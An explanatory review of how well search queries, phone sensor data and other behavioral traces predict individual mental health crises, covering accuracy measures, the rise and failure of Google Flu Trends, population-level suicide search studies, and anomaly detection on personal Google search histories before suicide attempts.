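# How reliable are behavioral traces as signals of individual mental health crises?

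## What counts as a behavioral trace, a crisis and a correct prediction?

A behavioral trace is a record that ordinary activity leaves behind, such as a search query, a phone's location log, a post on a social network or a message to a chatbot. A mental health crisis is a short period of acute danger or breakdown, such as a suicide attempt or the days in which someone loses touch with reality. Researchers, and later technology companies, have tried to infer crises from traces because phones and websites keep records all the time, while a clinician may see a patient for an hour every few weeks and depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to tell. It is hard to establish whether those records identify the right person at the right time, partly because the definitions of a crisis and a correct prediction vary between studies.

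### Four kinds of trace and two research traditions

Searches show what a person wants to know. They are private and short, and their wording rarely reveals the reason for them, since a nurse, a novelist and a suicidal person can type the same query. Phone sensors and logs record location, movement, calls, texts and screen time, and wristbands add pulse and sleep. These data record what people do without any explanation from them of what it means. People do explain themselves in posts, but they write for an audience and choose what it sees. Chatbot conversations are the newest kind of trace. They are private, like searches, but can run to hundreds of messages, and the chatbot's replies influence what the user writes next.

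The older of the two research traditions, infoveillance, tracks the health of populations through what people search for or post online. It grew out of "infodemiology", a term that dates from 2002 and at first meant the study of health information published on the web. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Eysenbach, 2009) widened the term to cover both the supply of information (websites and posts) and the demand for it (searches). Eysenbach's best-known study, from 2006, concerned influenza. Because Google did not share its search data, Eysenbach bought an advertisement that appeared beside flu-related searches and used the advertiser's statistics to measure search volume. Searches in Canada correlated with flu cases the following week. An earlier attempt with SARS, in 2003, had found no usable signal. By 2020 the field had grown enough that a scoping review, also titled *Infodemiology and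 Infoveillance* (Mavragani, 2020), assessed 338 documents.

None of this work requires knowing who is ill. A country's flu searches can rise and fall with its flu cases even if many of the searchers are healthy, as long as the healthy share stays roughly steady. But a steady share doesn't help determine whether a particular searcher is ill.

Digital phenotyping focuses on the individual. A phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits, and Jain, Powers and colleagues (2015) asked in *The digital phenotype* whether the way people use technology could help to diagnose an illness or forecast its course. Torous, Kiang and colleagues (2016), in *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry*, introduced the term "digital phenotyping" for the "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype" with phones and other personal devices. They had built a research app, Beiwe,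 and planned to test it with schizophrenia patients. They distinguished active data, which require the participant to do something, such as answer a survey or record a voice sample, from passive data, which devices collect without any effort from the participant. An older method, ecological momentary assessment (EMA), produces active data by having a phone prompt its owner several times a day with short questions about the present moment. Many studies now collect both kinds of data and use the EMA answers to evaluate the passive data.

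### Outcomes that studies merge

Distress is the broadest outcome. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, and most people who have such thoughts never act on them. Planning, attempting and dying by suicide are rarer and more serious, and some people attempt suicide with little planning. Self-injury without any wish to die is a separate behavior. A psychotic episode is a period of hallucinations, delusions or badly disordered thinking. A manic episode is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and increased energy. People may send more messages as they enter mania and fewer as they become depressed, so either a rise or a fall in messaging can be a sign of trouble.

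Researchers often combine several of these outcomes into one. The 14 phone and wearable studies in the scoping review *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (2026) used varied outcomes. One used a single item on a depression questionnaire, while others used next-day ideation reported by phone, a past history of attempts, or a weekly composite of attempts, psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Detecting a past attempt is not forecasting, but the score for doing so can be reported alongside scores for predicting the next week. Reviews of other methods also combine outcomes. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* pools 37 models that predict attempts or ideation. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) counted self-harm regardless of the person's motive or degree of suicidal intent.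 That definition is defensible for planning hospital care, but much less so for finding people who are about to attempt suicide.

### What each kind of ground truth can get wrong

Ground truth is the outcome or judgment that researchers score a detector against. All the usual kinds contain errors, and a detector can score well by reproducing them.

EMA answers come closest to the moment itself, but participants answered only about 62% of the prompts in the two studies reported in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017). If people ignore their phones when they feel worst, the most important answers are missing. The lowest point on the scale meant "not strong at all", so the researchers could not separate faint ideation from none. Frequent questions are also a burden, which keeps most studies short. *Association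 Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*, a study from Madrid, extended follow-up to six months by asking only two to four questions a day.

Researchers who study old searches or messages usually rely on survivors to report when a suicide attempt took place, which isn't possible for people who died. Survivors can misremember the date, and an error of a week invalidates any comparison between the week before an attempt and an ordinary week.

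Medical records don't rely on people's memory, and they cover people who would never join a study. But they miss anything that did not reach a clinic, and someone has to choose a diagnosis code for the rest. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 167 prediction models and 29 external validations, which test a model on data not used to build it. Diagnosis codes alone defined the outcome in 42% of these. The common faults the reviewers list include error-prone ways of establishing the outcome and predictors measured right up to the event, when a warning would have come too late.

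For posts and chats, researchers often ask clinicians who have never met the writer to read the text and rate the risk. Even if the clinicians agree with one another, a detector trained on their ratings learns to reproduce their judgments, and nobody has checked whether those judgments were right. Self-declared diagnoses are even easier to collect. If a user mentions having bipolar disorder, for example, researchers label the whole account as belonging to someone with the disorder. But some of these statements are false or out of date, and the comparison group includes people who have the same illness and never mention it. Having a condition that lasts for years is also weak evidence that someone is in a crisis, which lasts for days.

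### Measures of trust and accuracy

Researchers use "reliability" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where a reliable signal is one that people can trust. They mean that the same state gives the same signal. Two identical days at home should produce identical phone records, even on different makes of phone. Validity means that the signal reflects the state it is said to reflect. Long hours at home may come from social withdrawal, but also from a cold or a new job done from home. A step counter can be highly reliable and have no validity as a measure of suicidal thinking. Usefulness means that acting on the signal helps, which depends on matters outside the detector, such as who receives the alert and what they can offer. A valid alert can be useless if nobody responds, or harmful if it leads people to hide what they feel.

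Most published figures concern validity. Suppose that a detector monitors 1,000 people, of whom 20 have a crisis in the period of interest.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 12 of 61, or about 20%. PPV is lower where crises are rarer.

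These three figures apply to only one cutoff. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody decides how high it must be to trigger an alert. A lower cutoff catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.8 would mean that the case scores higher in 15,680 of them. The AUC doesn't show how many alerts will be false.

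AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are the right size, a property called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 of the people it assigns a 5% risk will go on to have the outcome. Doubling every predicted risk would leave a model's ranking, and therefore its AUC, unchanged, but would make its percentages badly wrong. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe one external test in which models of suicide death overstated the risk of the highest-scoring patients two- to fourfold. Developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 models.

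### Why timing matters

All of these measures assume a period within which a prediction counts as correct. For suicidal ideation, the suitable period may be very short. Kleiman and colleagues sent prompts four times a day, four to eight hours apart, to 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and to 36 patients on a psychiatric ward. In both groups, nearly three in ten ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely that person's ratings spread around their average. Almost every participant had at least one change this large. Some of this change may be noise in how people answer, and for someone whose ratings hardly vary, a small shift can amount to a standard deviation. Even so, changes within individuals over time, rather than differences between people, accounted for 47% of the variation in ideation among the past-year attempters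 and 33% among the inpatients.

In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, supplementing ordinary surveys with bursts of surveys ten minutes apart. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. The estimated duration of severe suicidal desire was 9.5 hours using the ordinary surveys alone, but 1.4 hours when the bursts were included. The estimate depends so much on survey frequency that it is probably unwise to treat either number as fixed. Intent to act passed more quickly than the desire to die. A person's current intent helped to predict later intent for two to three hours, whereas current desire helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours.

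Finding out who is at risk is therefore a separate task from finding out when they are at risk, which is why some researchers fit a separate model to each person. A yearly hospital record can show whether a detector picked out the right people, but not whether it caught a two-hour peak in risk, as an immediate alert would need to do.

Detecting a current state is also easier than forecasting a later one. In both of Kleiman's groups, hopelessness and loneliness rose and fell with ideation. But neither helped predict the next ideation rating, a few hours later, once the researchers accounted for current ideation.

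### What traces have to beat

Clinicians already have histories, diagnoses and questionnaires, so a trace is worth collecting only if it adds to them. For a long time, improving on them looked easy. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome. No category of risk factor stood out, and accuracy had not improved over that time. But the studies rarely combined several factors, so the result applies mainly to single factors.

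Later work on single factors has found much the same. *Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, a meta-analysis of 22 longitudinal studies of Chinese university students, reports previous ideation as the strongest significant predictor of later ideation, with an odds ratio of 3.38. Even a predictor this strong can make a poor screen. Suppose a fifth of the students who stay free of ideation had such thoughts before. An odds ratio of 3.38 then implies that about 46% of those who develop ideation had them too. A screen based on previous ideation would miss more than half of the cases and flag one in five of the other students.

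Franklin and colleagues urged researchers to turn to machine learning, which can weigh many factors together, and researchers did. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, sensitivity from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, but PPV only from 6% to 17%. They judged the algorithms no better than the older checklists and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They also distrust the higher PPVs in the literature, many of which come from studies that selected about as many cases as controls.

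Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more hopeful about a largely overlapping literature. The median AUC in external validation was 0.81, similar to that of models in heart and lung medicine, and five models did well on both ranking and calibration. They argue that pessimism about predicting suicide is not based on evidence, and that the alternative to a model is a clinician's unaided judgment. But they rated every development study at high risk of bias, and only 14 of the 167 models had any external validation.

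The two sets of figures are compatible, since a model can rank people well even if most of its alerts are wrong. The teams disagree about what the predictions should be used for. A calibrated percentage may help a clinician who is going to talk with the patient anyway. But an automatic alert is a yes-or-no decision about someone who may not have asked for help, and the figures from Spittal and colleagues are more relevant to that use.

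Behavioral traces have the most room to improve on conventional methods in short-term prediction. Most of the models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed predict outcomes over months, up to a year, and less than 1% of research on risk factors covers a week or less. EMA has begun to fill the gap. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) found 23 studies, which mainly tested how well familiar long-term predictors work over hours and days. But short-term predictions from traces also need to be compared with simply asking people. In both of Kleiman's groups, a person's present answer about suicidal thoughts was the only significant predictor of their next answer. A trace that predicted no better than that question would still have some value for people who do not answer it.

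## What did search data get wrong about flu, and do they track suicide in populations?

Google Flu Trends was a website that estimated current flu levels from Google searches. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008, later extended it to 28 countries, and closed it in 2015. Its history matters for mental health because its mistakes were easy to see. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a flu figure every week during the season, so anyone could check Google's estimate a week or two later. Researchers who apply the same idea to suicide wait much longer for official figures and still disagree about whether it works.

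### Fifty million queries and one variable

The CDC's flu figure is the percentage of visits to a network of doctors that are for influenza-like illness, a loose set of symptoms that includes fever. It takes one to two weeks to compile. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) set out to estimate the same percentage with a delay of about a day.

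They began with Google's US search logs from 2003 to 2008 and counted how often people typed each of the 50 million most common queries in each state each week. A query meant an exact string, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" had separate counts. They then divided each count by the total number of searches in that state and week, which removed the effect of Google's growth.

Next they tested each query separately. For each of nine US regions, they had 128 weeks of official flu data. They fitted a model to 96 of those weeks, checked its estimates against the other 32, and repeated this until every week had been used once for testing. This gave 36 correlations per query, which they averaged into a score. They fitted 450 million models in total. They used no medical knowledge and scored queries only on how closely they rose and fell with flu visits.

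To decide how many queries to keep, the researchers added them up in order of score and measured how well the total fit the flu data. The fit was best with the top 45, all of which concerned flu, its complications, related illnesses or remedies. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu. These included searches about high school basketball and the Oscars, which happen to share a season with flu. The fit dropped steeply after query 81, "oscar nominations".

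The last step was to add the 45 queries together and fit a single equation for all regions:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that belong to the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). When P and Q are small, a doubling of flu searches would mean roughly a doubling of flu visits if β1 were 1. Because Q is a plain sum, a popular query influences the estimate more than a rare one, and the model cannot give less weight to a query that has stopped tracking flu.

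The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures across the nine regions over 42 later weeks that the team had set aside. But those weeks covered little more than one ordinary flu season. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried healthy people might inflate the estimates by searching during a pandemic, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert.

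### A missed pandemic, then two years of overestimates

The first serious failure was an underestimate. In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread through the United States, but Google's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the estimates with official surveillance. The CDC's figure peaked at 2.7% of visits and Google's at 1.5%. Google's total for illness above the baseline during the wave was about 3% of the official total. In New York City, emergency departments recorded a peak of 14.3%, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

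Yet the national estimates and the official figures had a squared correlation of 0.91. Two curves can correlate strongly even when one is a small fraction of the other's height. The correlation also depends on which weeks are included. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave. That figure excludes two weeks of intense media attention, one of which was the week of the national peak.

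Cook and colleagues attributed the miss to a change in what people searched for. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and people made fewer of these searches in 2009 than expected for the level of flu. The season may have contributed, since people may describe illness differently in summer. In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. Searches about symptoms made up 69% of the new model's volume, up from 8%. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with flu levels in the spring wave, but Google had used data from that wave to build it. The model also did well nationally that autumn, which was a fairer test.

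Google Flu Trends then began to overestimate flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) counts overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Few people noticed at first because flu was mild in the winter of 2011–12. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was 2.86% and the official figure was 1.74%, so the estimate was 64% too high but off by only about one percentage point. A year later flu was more common, and the error became news. *Google Disease Trends*, the company's own post-mortem by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that Google estimated 10.56% for the week of 13 January 2013, while the CDC reported 4.52%.

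The often repeated "more than double" comes from that comparison, which is slightly unfair because the official figure had already passed its peak. Google's estimate peaked at 10.6% and the official figure at 6.1%. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates also placed the start of that season eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late. Copeland and colleagues say the system was meant mainly to get the start and the peak right, with the number of cases secondary.

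Simpler projections from official figures that were three weeks old came closer to the current level of flu than Google's estimates did. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) used only the most recent official figure as the forecast for the current week. This forecast was more accurate than Google Flu Trends in a comparison from March 2007 to August 2015 (Behavioral Scientist, *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*).

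### Three explanations for the errors

One explanation is overfitting, which means fitting a model to coincidences in past data that will not recur. Google had 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to fit them to (128 weeks in nine regions). Those points were not independent, because the weeks came from only four winters and neighboring regions have similar flu seasons. With so many candidates, many will match the flu data by chance or because they share a season with flu. The 45 chosen queries looked sensible, but a query about bronchitis can track winter almost as well as it tracks flu. Overfitting explains the failure of spring 2009 well. It explains the overestimates less well, because they came from a model that Google had fitted to a pandemic as well as to ordinary winters.

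Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's own product caused those errors. In June 2011 Google announced that its results now suggested further searches, and in February 2012 it announced that people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough would see possible diagnoses. Someone with an ordinary cough could now reach a flu query with one click. The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold moved closely with Google's errors, but this evidence is circumstantial. Nobody outside Google could rerun the model, because the company never published the queries it used. Google had a reason to keep them secret, since searches for one of them rose immediately when the New York Times printed it in 2008.

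Google's engineers blamed news coverage for the overestimates in 2012–13. They already had a filter that removed sudden spikes, since most surges after news reports last three to seven days. Copeland and colleagues argue that coverage in 2012–13 kept flu searches high for a whole season, which the filter was not designed to handle. Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had not produced errors of this kind, and the estimates were already about 65% too high in the winter before the heavy coverage.

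The two accounts are compatible, since a surge of anxious searching could have come on top of a lasting change in search behavior from 2011. Whatever each contributed, routine updates to the model would have prevented much of the error. Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google updated its models every year, but Copeland and colleagues admit that it had stopped because the 2009 model seemed to work. They calculate that retraining the old model on data through 2012 would have lowered the estimate for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%, and that a method giving each query its own weight would have lowered it to 5.82%, much closer to the official 4.52%. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), a paper on when to refit prediction models, also concludes that declining accuracy played a major role in the errors of 2011–12.

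### How searches became useful again

Google changed the model in 2013 to dampen search surges caused by news coverage and to weight queries separately. The next season, its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% too high. But when Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with official data, the time of year and Google's own recent errors, the average error fell from 0.21 percentage points to 0.09. With only 30 weeks of national data, the gain could have been luck, but it held up when they pooled results from ten regions. The searches did contain information about flu, but Google had not used official reports to correct its estimates.

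*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a model that is refit every week to the previous two years of data. ARGO estimates current flu levels from past official figures and 100 search queries, each with its own weight. A penalty sets the weights of unhelpful queries to zero, leaving 14 queries on average. The team made retrospective estimates for each week from March 2009 to July 2015, using only data that would have been available at the time, and compared each method with the naive rule that this week's flu level equals last week's official figure.

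| Method | Typical error relative to the naive rule, 2009–2015 | Same, 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Last three official figures only | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

ARGO also made mistakes. It underestimated the first week of the 2009 pandemic and missed the 2012–13 peak by a week, while Google Flu Trends missed that peak by about four weeks. Unlike Google Flu Trends, ARGO recovered. The next refit after the pandemic week shifted weight from past flu seasons to current searches.

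Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit simplicity for the fact that a forecast using one data point beat Google. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, doubts that simplicity makes forecasts accurate and asks whether adaptability does. ARGO supports Castle's view because it is complex, adapts every week, and beats a rule very similar to the one-number forecast.

Recent work suggests that raw search data has become worse. In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) forecast US flu hospitalizations with and without search data. Adding the raw data made the forecasts less accurate. After the team merged related queries, smoothed out noise and removed long-term trends, the same data improved national forecasts by 58% and state forecasts by 24%.

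### Do searches follow suicide rates?

Most population studies of suicide searches also use Google Trends, the public tool that Djorno and colleagues used. It shows a search term's popularity over time, scaled so that the highest point is 100.

Comparisons between places have given some of the more encouraging results. In *Behavioral Scientist's Searching For Suicide*, researchers describe how they compared the 50 US states over two years. Searches that expressed suicidal intent correlated with the number of suicide deaths (0.49 to 0.63), but searches for the plain word "suicide" did not. Residents' answers to a national survey about suicidal thoughts and behavior did not correlate with deaths either. Estimates from both searches and surveys were wrong more often in states with lower incomes, more crime and larger minority populations.

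*Absolutist Words From Search Volume Data Predict State-Level Suicide Rates* (2020) used an index of how often people in each state searched with absolutist words such as "completely" and "totally", which earlier research had linked to suicidal ideation. From 2004 to 2017, states and years with a higher index had higher suicide rates (β = 0.22), and the index also predicted suicides within one year (β = 0.16), after adjustment for state characteristics and historical trends. On the usual reading of β, a rise of one standard deviation in the index goes with a rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the suicide rate. The association is real but modest, and people may type these words for any purpose.

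Neither result shows that searches rise shortly before suicides do. A state with a high suicide rate tends to have a high rate every year, and it can differ from other states in many lasting ways. A warning system needs searches and suicides to be linked over time, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017) ran the most demanding test of whether searches track suicide rates, in *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*. They used monthly data from the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, beginning in 2004 and ending in 2010 or 2012. Their main concern was that any two series with a yearly cycle or a steady trend will correlate, even if they are unrelated. So they modeled the regular pattern in each search series, filtered both the searches and the suicides with that model, and correlated what remained. They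 did this for searches in each month from three months before the suicides to three months after.

Of 1,043 correlations, half were below 0.10 in size and 8.34% were statistically significant. Tran and colleagues conclude that this roughly matches the 5% expected by chance, which is a little generous to their argument. They found 87 significant results where chance would produce about 52, a difference that would be hard to attribute to luck if the tests were independent. But the tests reuse the same deaths and near-identical search terms, so they aren't independent, and the difference is difficult to interpret either way.

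The pattern of the results casts more doubt on a link between searches and suicide than their number does. The two largest correlations involved the same search term and the same group, older American women, yet more searches were followed by more suicides three months later (0.56) and fewer suicides two months later (−0.51). More searches for "depression" tended to precede lower suicide rates, and more searches about suicide prevention preceded higher rates among older men. It's hard to think of a psychological mechanism that would explain all of this. Still, the test could only rule out fairly strong links. With 84 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to count as significant, and the threshold is higher for some of the series, which were less than half that long.

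*The Validity of Google Trends Search Volumes for Behavioral Forecasting* (Barros, Melia and colleagues, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion using data from Ireland. The researchers trained models on suicides up to 2014 and forecast monthly suicides in 2015. A model using only past suicides was wrong by an average of 10.35 deaths a month. Adding searches for "depression" and "feeling down" reduced the error to 6.33, and a neural network with "feeling down" as its only search term reduced it to 4.14. Ireland recorded 425 suicides in 2015, about 35 a month, so these are large improvements.

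But 12 months is a short test, and Ireland had unusually few suicides in 2015. The average from 2004 to 2014 was about 42 a month, so a forecast that stayed near it would have been about six a month too high. Any added series that pushed the forecast down would have looked useful. Most of the correlations that Barros and colleagues found between searches and suicides were also negative, which doesn't fit well with the idea that searches reveal rising distress.

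Earlier studies disagree about whether suicides rise or fall as searches for "depression" and "suicide" increase. Barros and colleagues describe two that covered England in overlapping years. In one, searches that included the word "depression" were associated with more suicides in the same month, while searches for "suicide" had no relationship with suicides. In the other, more searches for "depression" were associated with fewer suicides, and more searches for "suicide" with more. An American study covering 2004 to 2007 found a correlation of −0.90 between searches for "suicide" and suicide deaths in the general population, but 0.70 among young people. One can explain each result afterwards, for instance by supposing that older people search for help and younger people for something else, but an explanation that fits either a positive or a negative correlation is no use for forecasting.

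### Noise in the tool and surges from the news

Some of this disagreement comes from Google Trends itself. Google computes each figure from a random sample of searches, keeps the result for 24 hours and then draws a new sample, so the same request gives different numbers the next day. The error is larger for rare terms and small places. As a rough guide, chance moves the figure by about 1% if the sample contains 10,000 searches for a term, and by about 10% if it contains 100. The tool also shows zero when searches fall below a privacy threshold that Google does not disclose, so a zero does not necessarily mean that nobody searched for the term.

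Tran and colleagues measured the effect by downloading the same series on ten consecutive days. Reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.99 for the United States but between 0.63 and 0.77 for Austria. Averaging the ten Austrian downloads raised it above 0.9 but also changed the findings. In a single Austrian download, searches for a common German word for suicide were positively correlated with suicides two months later (0.32). In the averaged data, that correlation disappeared and a negative one appeared at three months (−0.34).

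Google also revises the tool. Djorno and colleagues list changes to its data collection or location methods in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and reported search volumes rose after the 2022 change. At the start of 2024, the number of zeros in their own data increased by 40%. A rise in search volume over several years may therefore reflect a change at Google.

News and entertainment add a different kind of error, because they prompt suicide-related searches by people who are not necessarily at risk. Some films, songs and awareness campaigns have the word "suicide" in their titles, and both Tran's and Barros's teams had to remove such terms by hand. Searches also jump after news of a celebrity's suicide. Tran and colleagues cite a study in Britain and Japan in which searches rose after media reports, and other research in which most people who typed suicide-related queries went on to entertainment pages.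 Barros and colleagues tried to match the errors in their Irish forecasts to news stories, but the news data were too broad to show whether the two were linked.

Filtering out these surges, as Google tried to do for flu, may also remove searches by people at risk. Reports of a suicide may lead some vulnerable people to attempt it, which researchers call media contagion. If so, the surge comes from many curious people and a few whose risk has just risen, and a filter removes the searches of both. Lazer and colleagues raised the same objection to Google's repair of Flu Trends, which might fail when heavy news coverage coincides with widespread flu.

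### Why a regional link says little about a searcher

Suppose, though, that the tool were perfect and that regions with more searches always had more suicides. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the people who search are the people at risk. Inferring something about individuals from a correlation between groups is called the ecological fallacy. Imagine three regions of one million people each:

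| Region | People who search | Suicides among searchers | Suicides among everyone else | Rate per 100,000, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 5 | 95 | 10 |
| B | 100,000 | 15 | 135 | 15 |
| C | 150,000 | 30 | 170 | 20 |

Searching and suicide are perfectly correlated across the regions, but within each region searchers die by suicide at the same rate as their neighbors. An alert about a searcher in region C would therefore be no better than an alert about a random resident of that region. If someone pooled the regions, the suicide rate would look slightly higher for searchers, at 16.7 per 100,000 against 14.8, but only because more of them live in region C.

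Such a pattern could easily arise because a region with more suicides also has more bereaved relatives, local news reports and prevention campaigns, all of which lead people to search. Tran and colleagues point out that forecasting from search volume assumes that most people who search are suicidal and that searching is strongly tied to suicidal behavior, and they doubt both assumptions. In one survey they cite, 22.5% of young adults in the UK had looked online for content about suicide or self-harm, far more than could be near a crisis.

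It would be the same fallacy to conclude from the weak results over time that an individual's searches are uninformative. The United States had about 2,900 suicides a month in the period Tran and colleagues studied. Suppose all of those people had searched in their last month, along with a million other people. A 10% rise in suicides would add 290 searchers to about a million, a change of 0.03%, which would be too small to detect in national data even though searching had perfect sensitivity as a personal signal. To find out whether an individual's searches are informative, researchers have to look at the search histories of people whose outcomes they know.

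Several lessons from flu apply to that work. A detector should have to beat a trivial rule, such as assuming that a person's state has not changed since someone last asked. Researchers who screen thousands of possible signals against a few dozen suicide attempts face a worse overfitting problem than Google did. A person's searches, like a nation's, also depend partly on what the search engine suggests. But the sampling errors and false zeros of Google Trends do not affect a person's own search log.

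ARGO's method of correction is harder to apply to suicide and individual crises. ARGO could correct its flu estimates within a week because the CDC published a figure that showed the error. National suicide statistics take much longer, about two years in Ireland. Individual crises have no regular official count, and when a flagged person turns out to be safe, the alert may have been false or help may have come in time. A detector that began to overestimate risk, as Google's began to overestimate flu in 2011, could therefore continue without anyone being able to tell.

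## Do a person's own searches change before a suicide attempt?

Few researchers have been able to check whether a person's searches change before a suicide attempt, because the search companies that hold the logs rarely know which users attempted suicide, and hospitals that know about attempts don't have the logs. Loch and Kotov (2025), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, found 46 studies of search totals for populations but only nine that linked individuals' searches to their mental state, typically with 100 participants or fewer. To link searches to suicide attempts, researchers ask survivors to download and share their Google history.

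### Thirty attempts and each person's baseline

In *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* (2021), Areán, Pratap and colleagues interviewed 62 people who had attempted suicide at some point and had recently been in hospital. Of these, 26 supplied a search history. Of the other 36, 17 had technical problems, 15 were unwilling and four had no Google account. The 26 histories together contained about 350,000 queries, and the median history covered nearly four years.

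The researchers scored how close each query was in meaning to ten warning signs, such as anger, anxiety, emptiness, trouble in relationships and preparation for an attempt. They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. A query counted only if its score was at least 3.5 standard deviations above the average for that person's queries. For the median participant, 1.2% of queries met this threshold. The researchers also measured how often people searched and at what time of day.

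For each attempt, researchers compared the person's searches in the preceding 7, 15, 30 and 60 days with what was typical for that person. They counted a feature of the searches as changed if no more than 1% of the person's typical values were as high, or as low. Of the 30 attempts with a usable date and search data, 15 to 19 had at least one changed feature, depending on the length of the period. The change was prolonged in only seven (23%), with unusual searching from two months to a week before the attempt. No single kind of change preceded most attempts. General search patterns changed before nine, and searches related to suicide methods and searches related to anger each changed before seven.

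Some of these changes are probably coincidences. With a cutoff of 1% at each end, every feature has a 2% chance of looking unusual in an ordinary period. If there were 11 independent features, about 20% of ordinary periods would have at least one that looked unusual. The share expected by chance may be higher, because the features were grouped under 11 headings and some headings covered several. Still, the observed 50% to 63% is well above 20%, which suggests that searches did change before some of the attempts.

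*Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations* (Comtois, Smythe and colleagues, 2026) describes different patterns among participants in this pilot. Some participants' searches increased and then stopped completely a day before the attempt, while others' kept increasing to a peak. A simple rule based on the number of searches would miss one group or the other.

### A detector for the last two weeks

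The same research group then built a detector and tested it on 111 suicide attempts by 80 adults (Ren, Kerbrat and colleagues, 2026, *Applying Anomaly Detection Methods to Google Search Logs*). It uses anomaly detection, in which a model learns what is normal and flags departures from it. This suits suicide attempts because the model can learn from years of a person's ordinary searches, but there are usually only a few attempts, if any, to learn from.

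The first step resembles that of the earlier study. A small language model scores how close each query is in meaning to known warning signs and discards those that score low. Llama 3.1, a larger language model made by Meta, then classifies each remaining match as valid or not. A search for the plot of a film about divorce, for instance, is close in meaning to relationship trouble but is weak evidence of trouble in the searcher's own relationships. The researchers combine the surviving matches with measures of search behavior. They train the detector on searches from more than six months before the attempt, then use it to score the last 180 days. If the method works, the 14 days before the attempt should look more unusual than the rest of that 180-day period.

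The best model distinguished the last two weeks before an attempt from the preceding five and a half months with a median AUC of 0.75 across attempts. Models trained on one person's history did better than general models trained on everyone's normal searches. What people searched for contributed more to the predictions than when or how much they searched. The most informative features differed substantially between people but were consistent across attempts by the same person. A previous attempt might therefore show what to look for before another. For someone who has never made an attempt, a detector can still find unusual weeks, but there is less evidence about which of them matter.

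An AUC of 0.75 would still produce many false alerts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags 10% of ordinary days would catch about 37% of the days just before an attempt. Over the 180 days, that would mean about five correct alerts and 17 false ones. The researchers had chosen those 180 days because they ended in an attempt.

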